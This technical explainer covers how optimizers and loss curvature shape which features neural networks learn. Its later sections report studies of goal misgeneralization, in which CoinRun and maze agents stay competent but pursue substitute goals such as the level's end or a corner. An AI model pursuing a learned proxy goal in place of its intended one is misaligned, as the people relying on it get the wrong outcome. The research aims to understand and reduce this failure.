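Noisy gradients can lead to the same flat solutions even with small steps. Suppose we train the squared-weight model on (2, 1), but at each step we randomly add 0.5 to the target or subtract 0.5 from it. Each step multiplies u₁ by 1 − 8ηe and u₂ by 1 − 4ηe, where e is the error relative to the noisy target.

Equal and opposite errors shrink each weight, because together they multiply it by (1 + r)(1 − r) = 1 − r², which is less than 1. The fraction lost, r², is four times as large for u₁ as for u₂ because r is twice as large for u₁. As both weights shrink, the training output falls slightly below the target, and the gradient raises them again. Overall, u₁ falls and u₂ rises while the average training output stays close to 2.

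When v₁ and v₂ are negligible and the noise has size s, each step multiplies β₁/β₂² by about e^(−32η²s²) on average. With a step size η of 0.01 and noise s of 0.5, the output on (2, −1) falls from 1.81 to 0 after roughly 6,600 steps and to −1.9 after roughly 12,000.

Li, Wang and Arora proved a general result of this kind in 2021. With small steps, noise moves the weights along the zero-loss set over a number of steps proportional to 1/η². When the noise is in the labels, the weights drift toward solutions with a lower sum of curvatures. In the experiment described earlier, label noise helped an image network leave a bad solution. In the squared-weight model, it moves the network away from copying x₁, which is harmful if copying x₁ is the intended rule.

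Small batches also produce noise, but under squared error the noise disappears once the network fits the training data perfectly, and the drift stops. Under cross-entropy the noise becomes very small as the network's predictions become more confident, but it never quite disappears.

### SGD and Adam on misleading features

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Vasudeva and colleagues argue that networks trained with Adam rely less on such features than networks trained with SGD, because SGD tends to learn the simplest rule available.

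The theoretical example has two classes of points in a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line, which depends only on x₁, separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends and depends on x₂ as well.

They prove that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps turns every hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network toward the x₁ axis, which gives the straight boundary. Under sign descent, the units that detect the right-hand class point diagonally up or down, which gives a bent boundary. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the output. In experiments with finite data and cross-entropy, Adam again learned a more bent boundary, but this improved accuracy by only about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

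The gap was much larger in a test with handwritten digits. The zeros had a red patch in the corner, and the ones and twos had a green patch. After Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colors, a network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the images correctly and one trained with Adam classified 86%. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

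They then compared the optimizers on six data sets with spurious features. The first five rows of the table give worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature for which the network is least accurate. The last row gives ordinary test accuracy.

| Data set | Intended feature | Spurious feature | SGD (%) | Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird | Background | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
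| CelebA | Hair color | Sex | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of a demographic group | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Car or truck | Handwritten digit | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 3.2 |
| Boolean inputs | Function of eight inputs | One other input | 89.6 ± 1.9 | 97.9 ± 0.7 |

Adam has the higher average in every row, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the spread between runs, and Vasudeva and colleagues tried several settings for Adam there but took SGD's settings from earlier work. On CivilComments, SGD was also about 11 points worse on average across groups, so part of the gap probably comes from SGD training the language model poorly. MultiNLI is more convincing because the two optimizers' average accuracies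 differed by less than two points. On the Boolean data, SGD's accuracy ranged from 89.6% to 96.1% depending on how the researchers drew the starting weights.

In the MNIST-CIFAR dataset, each image has a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the digit matches the label in 95% of training images. Adam's worst-group accuracy was still low, at 14%. But when Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 85% for Adam and 71% for SGD. Both networks had learned a good deal about vehicles but relied mainly on the digits. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, worst-group accuracy was close to zero for both optimizers.

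In all six data sets, the spurious feature sometimes disagrees with the label, so a network that relies on it must memorize the exceptions to reach zero loss. The colored patches are closer to the two-weight problem, because the patch and the digit agree in every training image.

### Muon and the strength of a feature

Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting each weight separately. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of independent components, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon steps with all the nonzero strengths set to about 1, so weak components of the gradient change the weights as fast as strong ones. Muon would follow the same path as gradient descent in the two-weight network, because a matrix with one row has only one component.

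*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) explains the difference using a two-layer linear network with small starting weights. Gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, and the time to learn a component of strength s is proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon learns them in parallel at the same speed, so the time is proportional to √s and it finishes the weakest first. If one component is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns it in a quarter of the time, while the simplified Muon takes twice as long.

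To test how this affects behavior, they added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit, so that the pixel and the digit's shape each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel indicated a different digit. The SGD network followed the shape more often than the pixel, and the Muon network followed the pixel more often than the shape. A simple classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned both features but relied on them to different degrees.

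The result also depended on the pixel's brightness. With a dim pixel, SGD reached a higher accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough. Adam could do worse than SGD, contrary to the general pattern that Vasudeva and colleagues report. Dragutinović and colleagues compare peak accuracy during training, which is a weakness because in practice nobody can stop training at that peak without already having images that separate the two features.

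The two-weight example shows the same pattern for gradient descent and sign descent. If x₁ is the intended feature, gradient descent does better on the input (2, 1), where it gets 80% of the output from x₁ and sign descent gets 67%. Sign descent does better on the input (1, 2), where the shares are 20% for gradient descent and 33% for sign descent. Learning features more evenly reduces reliance on a misleading feature when that feature is strong, but increases it when the feature is weak.

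Dragutinović and colleagues also tested the optimizers on a problem with shared structure. A linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources had to apply the same rule to every pairing, but it trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and the simplified Muon both fit the training pairings perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the other 35.

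They found a similar difference in small transformers that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When tested on steps of −2, the model trained with SGD did nearly as well as on steps of 2, but the models trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did badly.

This second result is fragile, because SGD lost its advantage when Dragutinović and colleagues switched from squared error to cross-entropy, added layer normalization, or added the feedforward layers that transformers usually have. Language models normally use all three, so the experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to find shared structure in them. SGD is also hard to use at the scale of language models because training becomes unstable.

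### Small batches bring back the order

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, argue that Muon learns features in parallel only when its gradients contain little noise. The reason is easiest to see for a single weight, where Muon reduces to sign descent. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.2 and 0.1. Without noise, sign descent moves both by one full step. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 often flips the sign, so the average moves shrink to about 0.16 and 0.08 of a step. The first weight then moves twice as fast as the second on average, as it would under gradient descent. Noise has the same effect on the components of a matrix under Muon.

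They prove this for deep linear networks, assuming uncorrelated inputs, starting weights aligned with the data, and noise whose variance is proportional to the loss. With enough noise, the network again finishes learning strong components before weak ones. This separation is modest with two layers and becomes sharper with depth. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that it may be weaker in their model than in their experiments because the model spreads noise evenly across directions, while real batch noise lies in only a few.

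Restoring the order doesn't restore the same solution. They also study a model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, trained with squared error from tiny starting weights. Gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest sum of |βᵢ|, while sign descent with heavy noise reaches the one with the smallest sum of |βᵢ|^(3/2). For the two-weight problem, we can calculate where each method ends.

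| Training method | Coefficients | Output on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign descent, no noise | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| Sign descent, heavy noise | (0.89, 0.22) | 1.56 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 |

If each coefficient were a product of 20 weights instead of two, the noisy version would also end almost exactly at (1, 0). Jacobs and Burkholz tested a model of that depth on a problem where only five inputs mattered. Sign descent on the full data set reached a low training loss but got many coefficients wrong. With small batches or added noise, it recovered the right five.

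The evidence from larger networks is indirect. It comes from measurements of effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks, and the rank of one important attention matrix differed by about 42% across the range of batch sizes. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the step size was also scaled. Both increases were consistent across runs but tiny, and a lower rank doesn't show which features a model relies on.

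Other experiments give mixed support for the noise argument. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam's boundary was less bent with batches of 50 than with the full data set, as expected. But in the problem with seven sources, the simplified Muon failed to find the shared rule even though each batch held only 14 examples. Signum also looks like an exception because it favors the max-norm margin at every batch size, probably because it averages gradients over many steps before taking the sign, which removes much of the noise.

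### Does any optimizer favor the intended rule?

No optimizer can favor a rule for being the intended one, because optimizers receive only the training data and the loss. In the two-weight problem, one designer might want the network to copy x₁ and another might want it to double x₂. Both would supply the same example, so any given optimizer would produce the same network for both. The two rules give different outputs on (2, −1), so that network can match at most one of them there.

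Optimizers favor some features over others, but these preferences depend partly on arbitrary choices, such as the scale of an input. If we rescale x₂ as in the weight-decay example, so that the training input is (2, 10), sign descent from (0, 0) ends at (1/6, 1/6). The model's output on the rescaled test input changes from 0.67 to −1.33, so the machine turns left, as it does with gradient descent.

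A designer who knows that the misleading feature is the stronger one has some reason to prefer Adam, or Muon with large batches. But they can often get a more reliable result by adding training examples in which the two features disagree. In the two-weight network, one such example makes every optimizer that fits the data reach the same solution.

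## What happens along directions the data constrain only weakly?

Many data sets contain a few examples that separate two rules which otherwise agree. The direction between the rules then has a little curvature, and gradient descent moves along it, but slowly. In a linear model trained with infinitesimal steps, the distance from the best-fitting weights along a direction of curvature κ shrinks as

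distance at time t = starting distance · e^(−κt)

The same holds approximately for a neural network close to a minimum, where the curvature barely changes. A model is sloppy if its curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude. Training can then converge along the stiff (high-curvature) directions while the weights along the sloppy (low-curvature) ones are still near their starting values.

### One example in a thousand

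Suppose one training input in a thousand in the two-weight problem is (2, −1), with target 2, and all the others are still (2, 1). Only the weights (1, 0), which copy x₁, now fit every example. If we halve the squared error, which halves every curvature, the curvature along (2, 1) is 5 instead of 10, and the curvature along the formerly flat direction (1, −2) is 0.0032. Training is about 1,560 times slower along (1, −2) than along (2, 1).

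From the start (−1, 1), training goes as follows.

| Time t | Training loss | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.51 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.98 | −1.20 |
| 147 | 0.002 | 2.00 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 2.00 | 1.87 |

By t = 1 the loss has fallen by 99.9%, but the machine steered by this network still wrongly turns left on (2, −1), even though the training data include the correct answer. Stopping training at this point would produce almost the same network as leaving out the rare example.

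### Measured curvatures

In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) measured the curvature of the training loss for a 20-layer image network with about 270,000 weights, which classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. They found about one stiff direction for each of the ten classes. Below these, each factor of ten in curvature contained roughly the same number of directions, with no obvious lower limit.

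This pattern emerged during training. When Bauer and colleagues shuffled the labels, the network still fitted all the images, but training increased the number of moderate and large curvatures instead of the number of tiny ones. So the spectrum depends on the task, not only on having many weights. Their estimate used 1,500 images and ten classes, so it could detect at most 15,000 nonzero curvatures, but the shape of the estimated spectrum settled quickly as they added images.

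*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) found that enlarging a small network only added curvatures at or near zero.

There is less evidence for language models. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) analyzes a small GPT-style model on a toy task, which is to shift each letter of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet. The largest curvature was about 217 and most were near zero. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that curvatures fall off roughly as a power law in a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. But this calculation varied only the singular values of the weight matrices and ignored interactions between layers.

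Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found that approximations ignoring those interactions can be badly wrong even in mid-sized language models. They avoided the approximation by comparing gradients at two nearby weight settings, and estimated spectra this way for models with up to 100 billion weights. The typical error of this comparison is around 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.01 in a common 16-bit format. The 16-bit error could easily hide directions as sloppy as the one in the two-weight example.

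### Why some directions are slow

In a linear model, the curvatures come from the data. A direction is stiff if the inputs vary a lot along it and sloppy if they vary little. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, found that photographs, text and bird recordings all vary in this uneven way, with strengths spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. They therefore analyzed linear models in which the i-th largest curvature is

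κᵢ = e^(−(i−1)c)

where a larger c means sloppier data. With a step size near 1, T training steps mostly fit the directions with curvature above 1/T. If c is 0.5, that is 14 directions after 1,000 steps and 19 after 10,000. Ten times as much training buys only five more directions.

Mao and colleagues then examined what makes the outputs of many randomly initialized models vary over the course of training. The targets account for most of the variation in the leading few dimensions, while the starting weights account for the smaller variation in the many remaining ones. The contribution of the starting weights is proportional to the variance of the initialization. If the starting weights are small compared with the true weights, all the models follow nearly the same low-dimensional path. Longer training can raise the number of dimensions the paths span, because differences between the starting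 weights then show up along more of the slow directions.

Researchers wanted to explain earlier experiments on networks with 0.6 to 50 million weights, which varied the architecture, optimizer and regularization. In those experiments, fifty dimensions captured 98% of a measure of the distances between the networks' predictions. This pattern did not hold when the networks started far from the standard initialization.

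Agreement between runs can be misleading. In the two-weight problem, every run that starts near (0, 0) outputs about 1.2 on (2, −1) at t = 1 because none of them has learned the rare example yet. The linear analysis covers only outputs on the training inputs, so it doesn't show how far the models diverge on other inputs.

Mao and colleagues note that sloppy models in biology often predict well even under new conditions, such as an untested drug regimen. This makes sense if predictions under the new conditions depend on the same stiff directions as those under the old ones. The two-weight model fails on the input (2, −1) because its output there depends heavily on the sloppy direction.

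Depth, as well as data, can make curvature uneven. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied deep linear networks whose inputs vary equally in every direction. They proved that, from a specially aligned start, the nonzero curvatures still split into two clusters, and that the ratio between the clusters grows in proportion to the number of layers. In their simulations, seven layers gave a ratio of about seven, which is far too small to explain a spread of many orders of magnitude.

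### Sloppy directions that change nothing

A weight that stays near its random initial value matters only if it affects an output. Kühn and Rosenow attributed most of the flat directions they counted to symmetries, and also tested how those symmetries survive in a nonlinear network. In a two-layer linear network, the second layer can undo any reversible mixing of the hidden units.

Kühn and Rosenow introduced the nonlinearity gradually, multiplying negative signals by 1 − ε and raising ε from 0 (a linear network) to 1 (ReLU). In a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, the curvatures that started at zero grew in proportion to ε² and mostly stayed small. Twenty of them, one for each hidden unit, stayed at exactly zero, because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The low-curvature directions of the full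 ReLU network lay almost entirely within the linear network's symmetry directions.

For the larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the computation was limited to the 5,000 stiffest of 410,880 directions. These covered 95% of the 900 directions that the linear comparison predicts to be stiff. The remaining 400,000 or so must therefore be almost entirely approximate symmetries and directions in which the images hardly vary.

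Exact symmetries never affect behavior, but approximate ones can. Take a network that computes

f = ReLU(x₁ + s·x₂) + (1 − s)·ReLU(x₂)

When x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the output is x₁ + x₂ for every s between 0 and 1. Changing s is a symmetry of the linear version of this network, and training on positive inputs can't determine s. But on the input (3, −2), the output is 3 if s = 0 and 1 if s = 1. A direction can look like a harmless symmetry on the training data because those data never switch the ReLUs off.

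*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026), which borrows its title from the 2016 study, gives a different account of the large group of near-zero curvatures. The group persists even when training examples far outnumber weights, so a shortage of constraints can't fully explain it. Arjevani also argues that symmetries of the weights don't account for much of the pattern, and traces it instead to a nearby, more symmetric version of the problem.

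In one example, a three-layer ReLU network separates two clusters of points. Removing the bias from its last layer makes every nonzero curvature occur twice and leaves many curvatures at exactly zero. Restoring the bias splits two of the pairs, but many curvatures remain near zero. The symmetry in this account is a property of the Hessian, which averages over the training distribution, so moving the parameters along a near-zero direction may still change the network's outputs on other inputs.

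### Sloppy directions that carry behavior

Some sloppy directions in a large language model do matter. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues studied OLMo-2, a seven-billion-weight model with public training data. They estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens and removed the lowest-curvature components of certain weight matrices.

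The edited model recited far less memorized text. It also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but it could still reason logically and answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant facts.

Memorized text depends on flat directions, even though a small change can easily spoil a memorized passage. Merullo and colleagues explain that each memorized example has high curvature along its own direction, but the directions differ between examples, so averaging over the data makes them flat. The rare example in the two-weight problem works the same way. Alone, it gives the direction (1, −2) a curvature of 3.2, but averaging it with 999 examples that contribute no curvature there reduces this to 0.0032.

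The curvature estimate is approximate and treats each weight matrix separately, so the exact ordering of directions may be unreliable. Removing a component is also a much bigger change than a small step along it. Still, the loss of particular abilities is direct evidence that directions with low average curvature can matter. It also shows that training can learn things along these directions, given enough time.

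### Weight decay against a rare example

More time doesn't help if weight decay is stronger than the data. Along a direction of curvature κ, decay of strength λ stops the weights at a fraction

κ / (κ + λ)

of the way from the smallest-norm solution to the one that fits every example. With κ = 0.0032 and λ = 0.01, this fraction is 24%. The two-weight network settles near (0.85, 0.30), where its output on (2, −1) is about 1.4 instead of 2. Its output on (2, 1) is 1.996, so the common examples give almost no sign of a problem.

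If a small share p of the training inputs are (2, −1), the curvature is about 3.2p. At this decay strength, that input has to make up 0.3% of the data to move the network halfway to the right answer, and 2.8% to move it 90% of the way.

With an output of 1.4, the machine still turns right, but a change of units can make weight decay determine the action. If we again record x₂ in units ten times smaller, the smallest-norm solution outputs −1.85 on the rare input. With one rare example in 1,000, the output settles at 0.48 and the machine turns right. With one in 10,000, it settles at −1.33 and the machine turns left, however long training continues. The action changes from right to left when the frequency of rare examples falls below about six in 10,000.

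### How often must the deciding case appear?

Without weight decay, the number of times the network trains on the rare example matters more than that example's share of the data. Suppose the two-weight network starts at (−1, 1) and trains on one example at a time with a step size of 0.001. It must train on (2, −1) about 147 times before the machine turns right. That takes 147,000 steps if the example appears once in 1,000 steps, and 1.47 million if it appears once in 10,000.

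The optimizer can change this count. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) shows that gradient descent makes less progress than Adam on rare classes, both in a transformer and in a linear model with random inputs. Rarity alone doesn't cause the difficulty, because gradient descent fits all the classes quickly when the inputs are nearly perpendicular and training on one hardly affects the others.

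Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out a related limit for learned goals in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their example, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the intended goal of reaching the cheese from the substitute goal of reaching the corner.

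Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and training stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best average reward. If at most 1% of the mazes separate the goals, training can stop at a mouse that always runs to the corner. This mouse does as well as possible in the other mazes and loses at most 1 in each separating maze, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this outcome is possible in general, but their theorem doesn't predict how often training produces a corner-seeking mouse.

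One proposed remedy is to choose training mazes with high regret, which is the gap between the mouse's reward and the best possible reward in that maze. A mouse that ignores the cheese then gets more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. If training comes within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the mouse comes within 0.01 of the best average reward on any mix of the available mazes.

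In grid-world experiments, training on randomly drawn mazes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Choosing mazes with regret-based methods made this less common but didn't eliminate it. These methods also depend on the designer being able to generate mazes where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior, and to reward the right behavior in them.

Increasing the share of separating examples has a large effect in the two-weight network too. If half the training inputs are (2, −1), the curvatures are 4 and 1, and training along the slowest direction is about 300 times faster than when only one input in a thousand is (2, −1). Weight decay of 0.01 then lowers the output on (2, −1) only from 2 to 1.995.

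## When several features predict the label perfectly, which one does a network use?

A network usually relies on the feature it learns fastest and often ignores the others completely. Researchers test this by training on data where several features always agree, then testing on inputs where they conflict. The input (2, −1) is such a test for the two-weight network. The same method can test which goal a player has learned in a game, if what the game rewards always coincides with something else during training.

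### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets from features of known complexity, measured by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to predict the label from that feature alone. A linear feature, with one class on the left and the other on the right, needs one piece. A five-band feature, where the classes alternate along a line, needs four.

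Their main data set had one simple linear feature and 49 complex five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the linear feature cut the networks' score from 1 to 0.5, the level of random guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex features left the score at 1 and hardly changed the outputs. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and also when there were 249 complex features and one simple one.

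The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones.

They found the same pattern in a stricter version of the MNIST-CIFAR images from the optimizer experiments, in which the digit and the vehicle agreed in every training image. Four standard image networks classified by the digit alone, and swapping the photographs had no effect on their outputs. When trained on the photographs alone, one of the four told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. The hidden layers may still contain information about the vehicles, as they did in the looser version.

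A network can rely on the simple feature even when it is less predictive. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature only 95% predictive and combined it with seven-band features that were each 100% predictive. The networks still relied on the linear feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay didn't help. The complex features predicted the training labels better, so the training loss had not left the choice open. The networks fitted 98% to 100% of the training examples anyway, presumably by memorizing many of those the linear feature got wrong.

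Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and small random starting weights. Of the d inputs, one is a linear feature, one is a three-band feature and the rest are noise. After a few training steps, the network classifies almost every new example correctly. At that point, its weights on the linear feature are about √d times as large as its weights on the three-band feature, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the three-band weights have barely moved from their random starting values.

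All of this evidence comes from data built for the experiments. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have had to use data with obvious features because they had no general definition of a "feature". They define the term rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

### The first feature removes the error

Each weight's gradient contains the remaining error as a factor. Once one feature has brought the error close to zero, the weights on the other features barely change.

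In the model built from squared weights, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², the feature with the larger input can get almost all the weight. The coefficients during training are 2α² sinh(xᵢν), where ν is proportional to the error added up over time. With the training input (2, 1), target 2 and α = 0.01, the output reaches the target when ν is about 4.6. At that point β₁ is 0.995 and β₂ is only 0.01. β₂ stays small because fitting the target with x₁ removes the error that would otherwise make β₂ grow. If x₁ had been missing from the data, the error would have lasted until ν reached 9.9 and β₂ reached 2.

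The effect is similar under cross-entropy. When a classifier's confidence in the correct answer rises from 50% to 99.3%, the error factor in the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 75.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in a case where the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example with two classes of points in a plane. If no straight line separates the classes, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that depends on both coordinates. If the points shift slightly so that a line separates them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and the Adam optimizer did not restore the curved boundary. However, Adam produced a more bent boundary in experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues, so the optimizer's effect probably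 depends on the problem.

### Color, scale, shape and orientation

The features in a real image don't come with a known number of bands, so Scimeca, Oh and colleagues measured which cues networks use when all of them predict the label equally well (*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, 2021). Their images showed simple colored shapes in three classes. In training, color, scale, shape and orientation always matched, so any one of them identified the class. The test images contained every combination of these features.

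In experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, a fully connected network and a vision transformer both classified almost entirely by color. Their test accuracy was near 100% when scored against color and 33.3%, or chance, when scored against any other cue. A convolutional network also used color most, but it made some use of scale, shape and orientation. The ranking of cues barely changed across ten random starts, and when color was left out, scale became the most used cue.

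When classifying photographs of faces into two classes, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully explained the networks' answers, so the networks probably also used another cue that nobody had labeled.

Scimeca and colleagues then asked how much of weight space corresponds to each cue. Ordinary training rarely produces a network that uses orientation, so they made one by training on all the combinations with orientation as the label. They connected it to a network that uses color by a curve along which the loss on the original training data stays near zero. Networks on most of the curve classified by color, and the switch to orientation came close to the orientation end.

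They also moved the weights of each network by a random amount and trained it again on the original data. The color network returned to using color even after large moves. The other networks shifted toward using color as the moves got larger, and the orientation network shifted soonest.

Both results suggest that color solutions occupy much more of the zero-loss set, but neither measures volume. A curve's length is weak evidence about volume in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The second experiment measures the distance over which a solution attracts training, which is arguably more useful than volume.

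The proposed explanation is that simple functions take up more of weight space. To estimate complexity, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error:

| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This matches the order in which the convolutional network used the cues. The distances in the retraining experiment give almost the same order, except that shape comes ahead of scale.

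The explanation relies on an earlier bound on the probability that a network with random weights computes a particular function. For a function with complexity K, this probability is at most about 2^(−aK+b), where a and b are constants. The bound makes each complex function unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that every simple function is likely. Gradient descent also doesn't draw weights at random. The match between complexity and preference is therefore good evidence that the two are correlated, but weaker evidence that volume is the reason.

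### Availability

Complexity is only one property that can affect how quickly a network learns a feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input, for example because it has large values or covers many pixels.

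In one experiment, the data came from two hidden features, each a noisy signal of the class, and one was multiplied by a larger factor to make it more available. The baseline was the best possible classifier, which uses a feature only as much as its predictivity justifies. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. When the larger feature was only 85% predictive but 64 times as large as the other, networks still relied on it more than the best classifier did, and this excess was greater in deeper networks.

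These features are imperfect predictors, so they disagree on some examples in the data. Availability influenced the networks despite the evidence from those examples. When two features agree on every example, nothing in the data counteracts availability's influence.

Hermann and colleagues also analyzed wide two-layer networks in the kernel regime, using low-noise data and an approximation to the ReLU kernel. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's strength and μ is the distance of each class average from the boundary. More predictive features have a larger μ, but the network is still more sensitive to an 85% predictive feature than to a 90% predictive one if the first is about 24% stronger. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, because the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative.

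They prove that linear networks do not have this bias, in the sense that rescaling a feature does not change the shape of the fitted function, because a linear kernel can fit only one shape to these data. Each feature's contribution to that function still grows with the square of its strength. The theorem is therefore consistent with the two-weight network, where gradient descent from (0, 0) takes 80% of the output from the stronger feature. The linear models in their experiments were close to unbiased, most likely because the disagreements in the data determined the models' weights.

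The effect also appears in images. A standard image network learned to classify pictures of a circle and a square, where the color of each shape predicted the class imperfectly. The network relied on the circle when it was larger, even if the square's color was more predictive. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's color each improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

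A feature's availability may be partly set before training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when two features predict the label equally well, networks mainly represent the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. But *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so the measurement is not fixed in advance. The measure can also miss a shortcut if the network learns another one sooner.

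### Running past the coin

The best-known experiments on learned goals have the same design. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the original version, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the coin is always at the far right, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are the same thing.

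Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this version and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin did have a small influence.

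The agent consists of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a single trained system can have more than one learned goal. The critic predicted the most reward beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The actor had learned to move right. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases.

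Agents in other games also learned substitutes for the intended goal. A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner later went to that corner and ignored the cheese when it was elsewhere. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests and trained in mazes with few keys. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

### How much variation is enough?

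Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents ran past the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more. Their agents normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% would be about 2,000 levels that separate the two goals. The researchers tested no share between zero and 2%.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level. A similar approach worked less well in the cheese maze of Langosco and colleagues, where the agent kept using location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

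More recent work shows that 2% is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares from 0.001% to 10% in three grid-world games, using ordinary training on randomly drawn levels.

| Game | Unintended goal | Share of separating levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

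The tenfold difference may come from availability. The cheese and the dish both change position from maze to maze, so an agent must learn to look for objects whichever one it pursues. The corner never moves, so an agent can learn to go there without looking for anything.

Choosing levels by regret, the method described in the previous section, usually lowered the required share. The strongest version generalized correctly at every nonzero share tested, but it used the exact best possible score for each level. In the game with keys and chests, one version that estimated this score did worse than ordinary training.

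The learned goal also changed gradually from "go to the corner" to "go to the cheese". When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a fixed maze, agents trained with more separating levels reached it in a larger share of positions. Agents between the two goals reached the cheese only when it was in certain places.

### Goals learned in sequence

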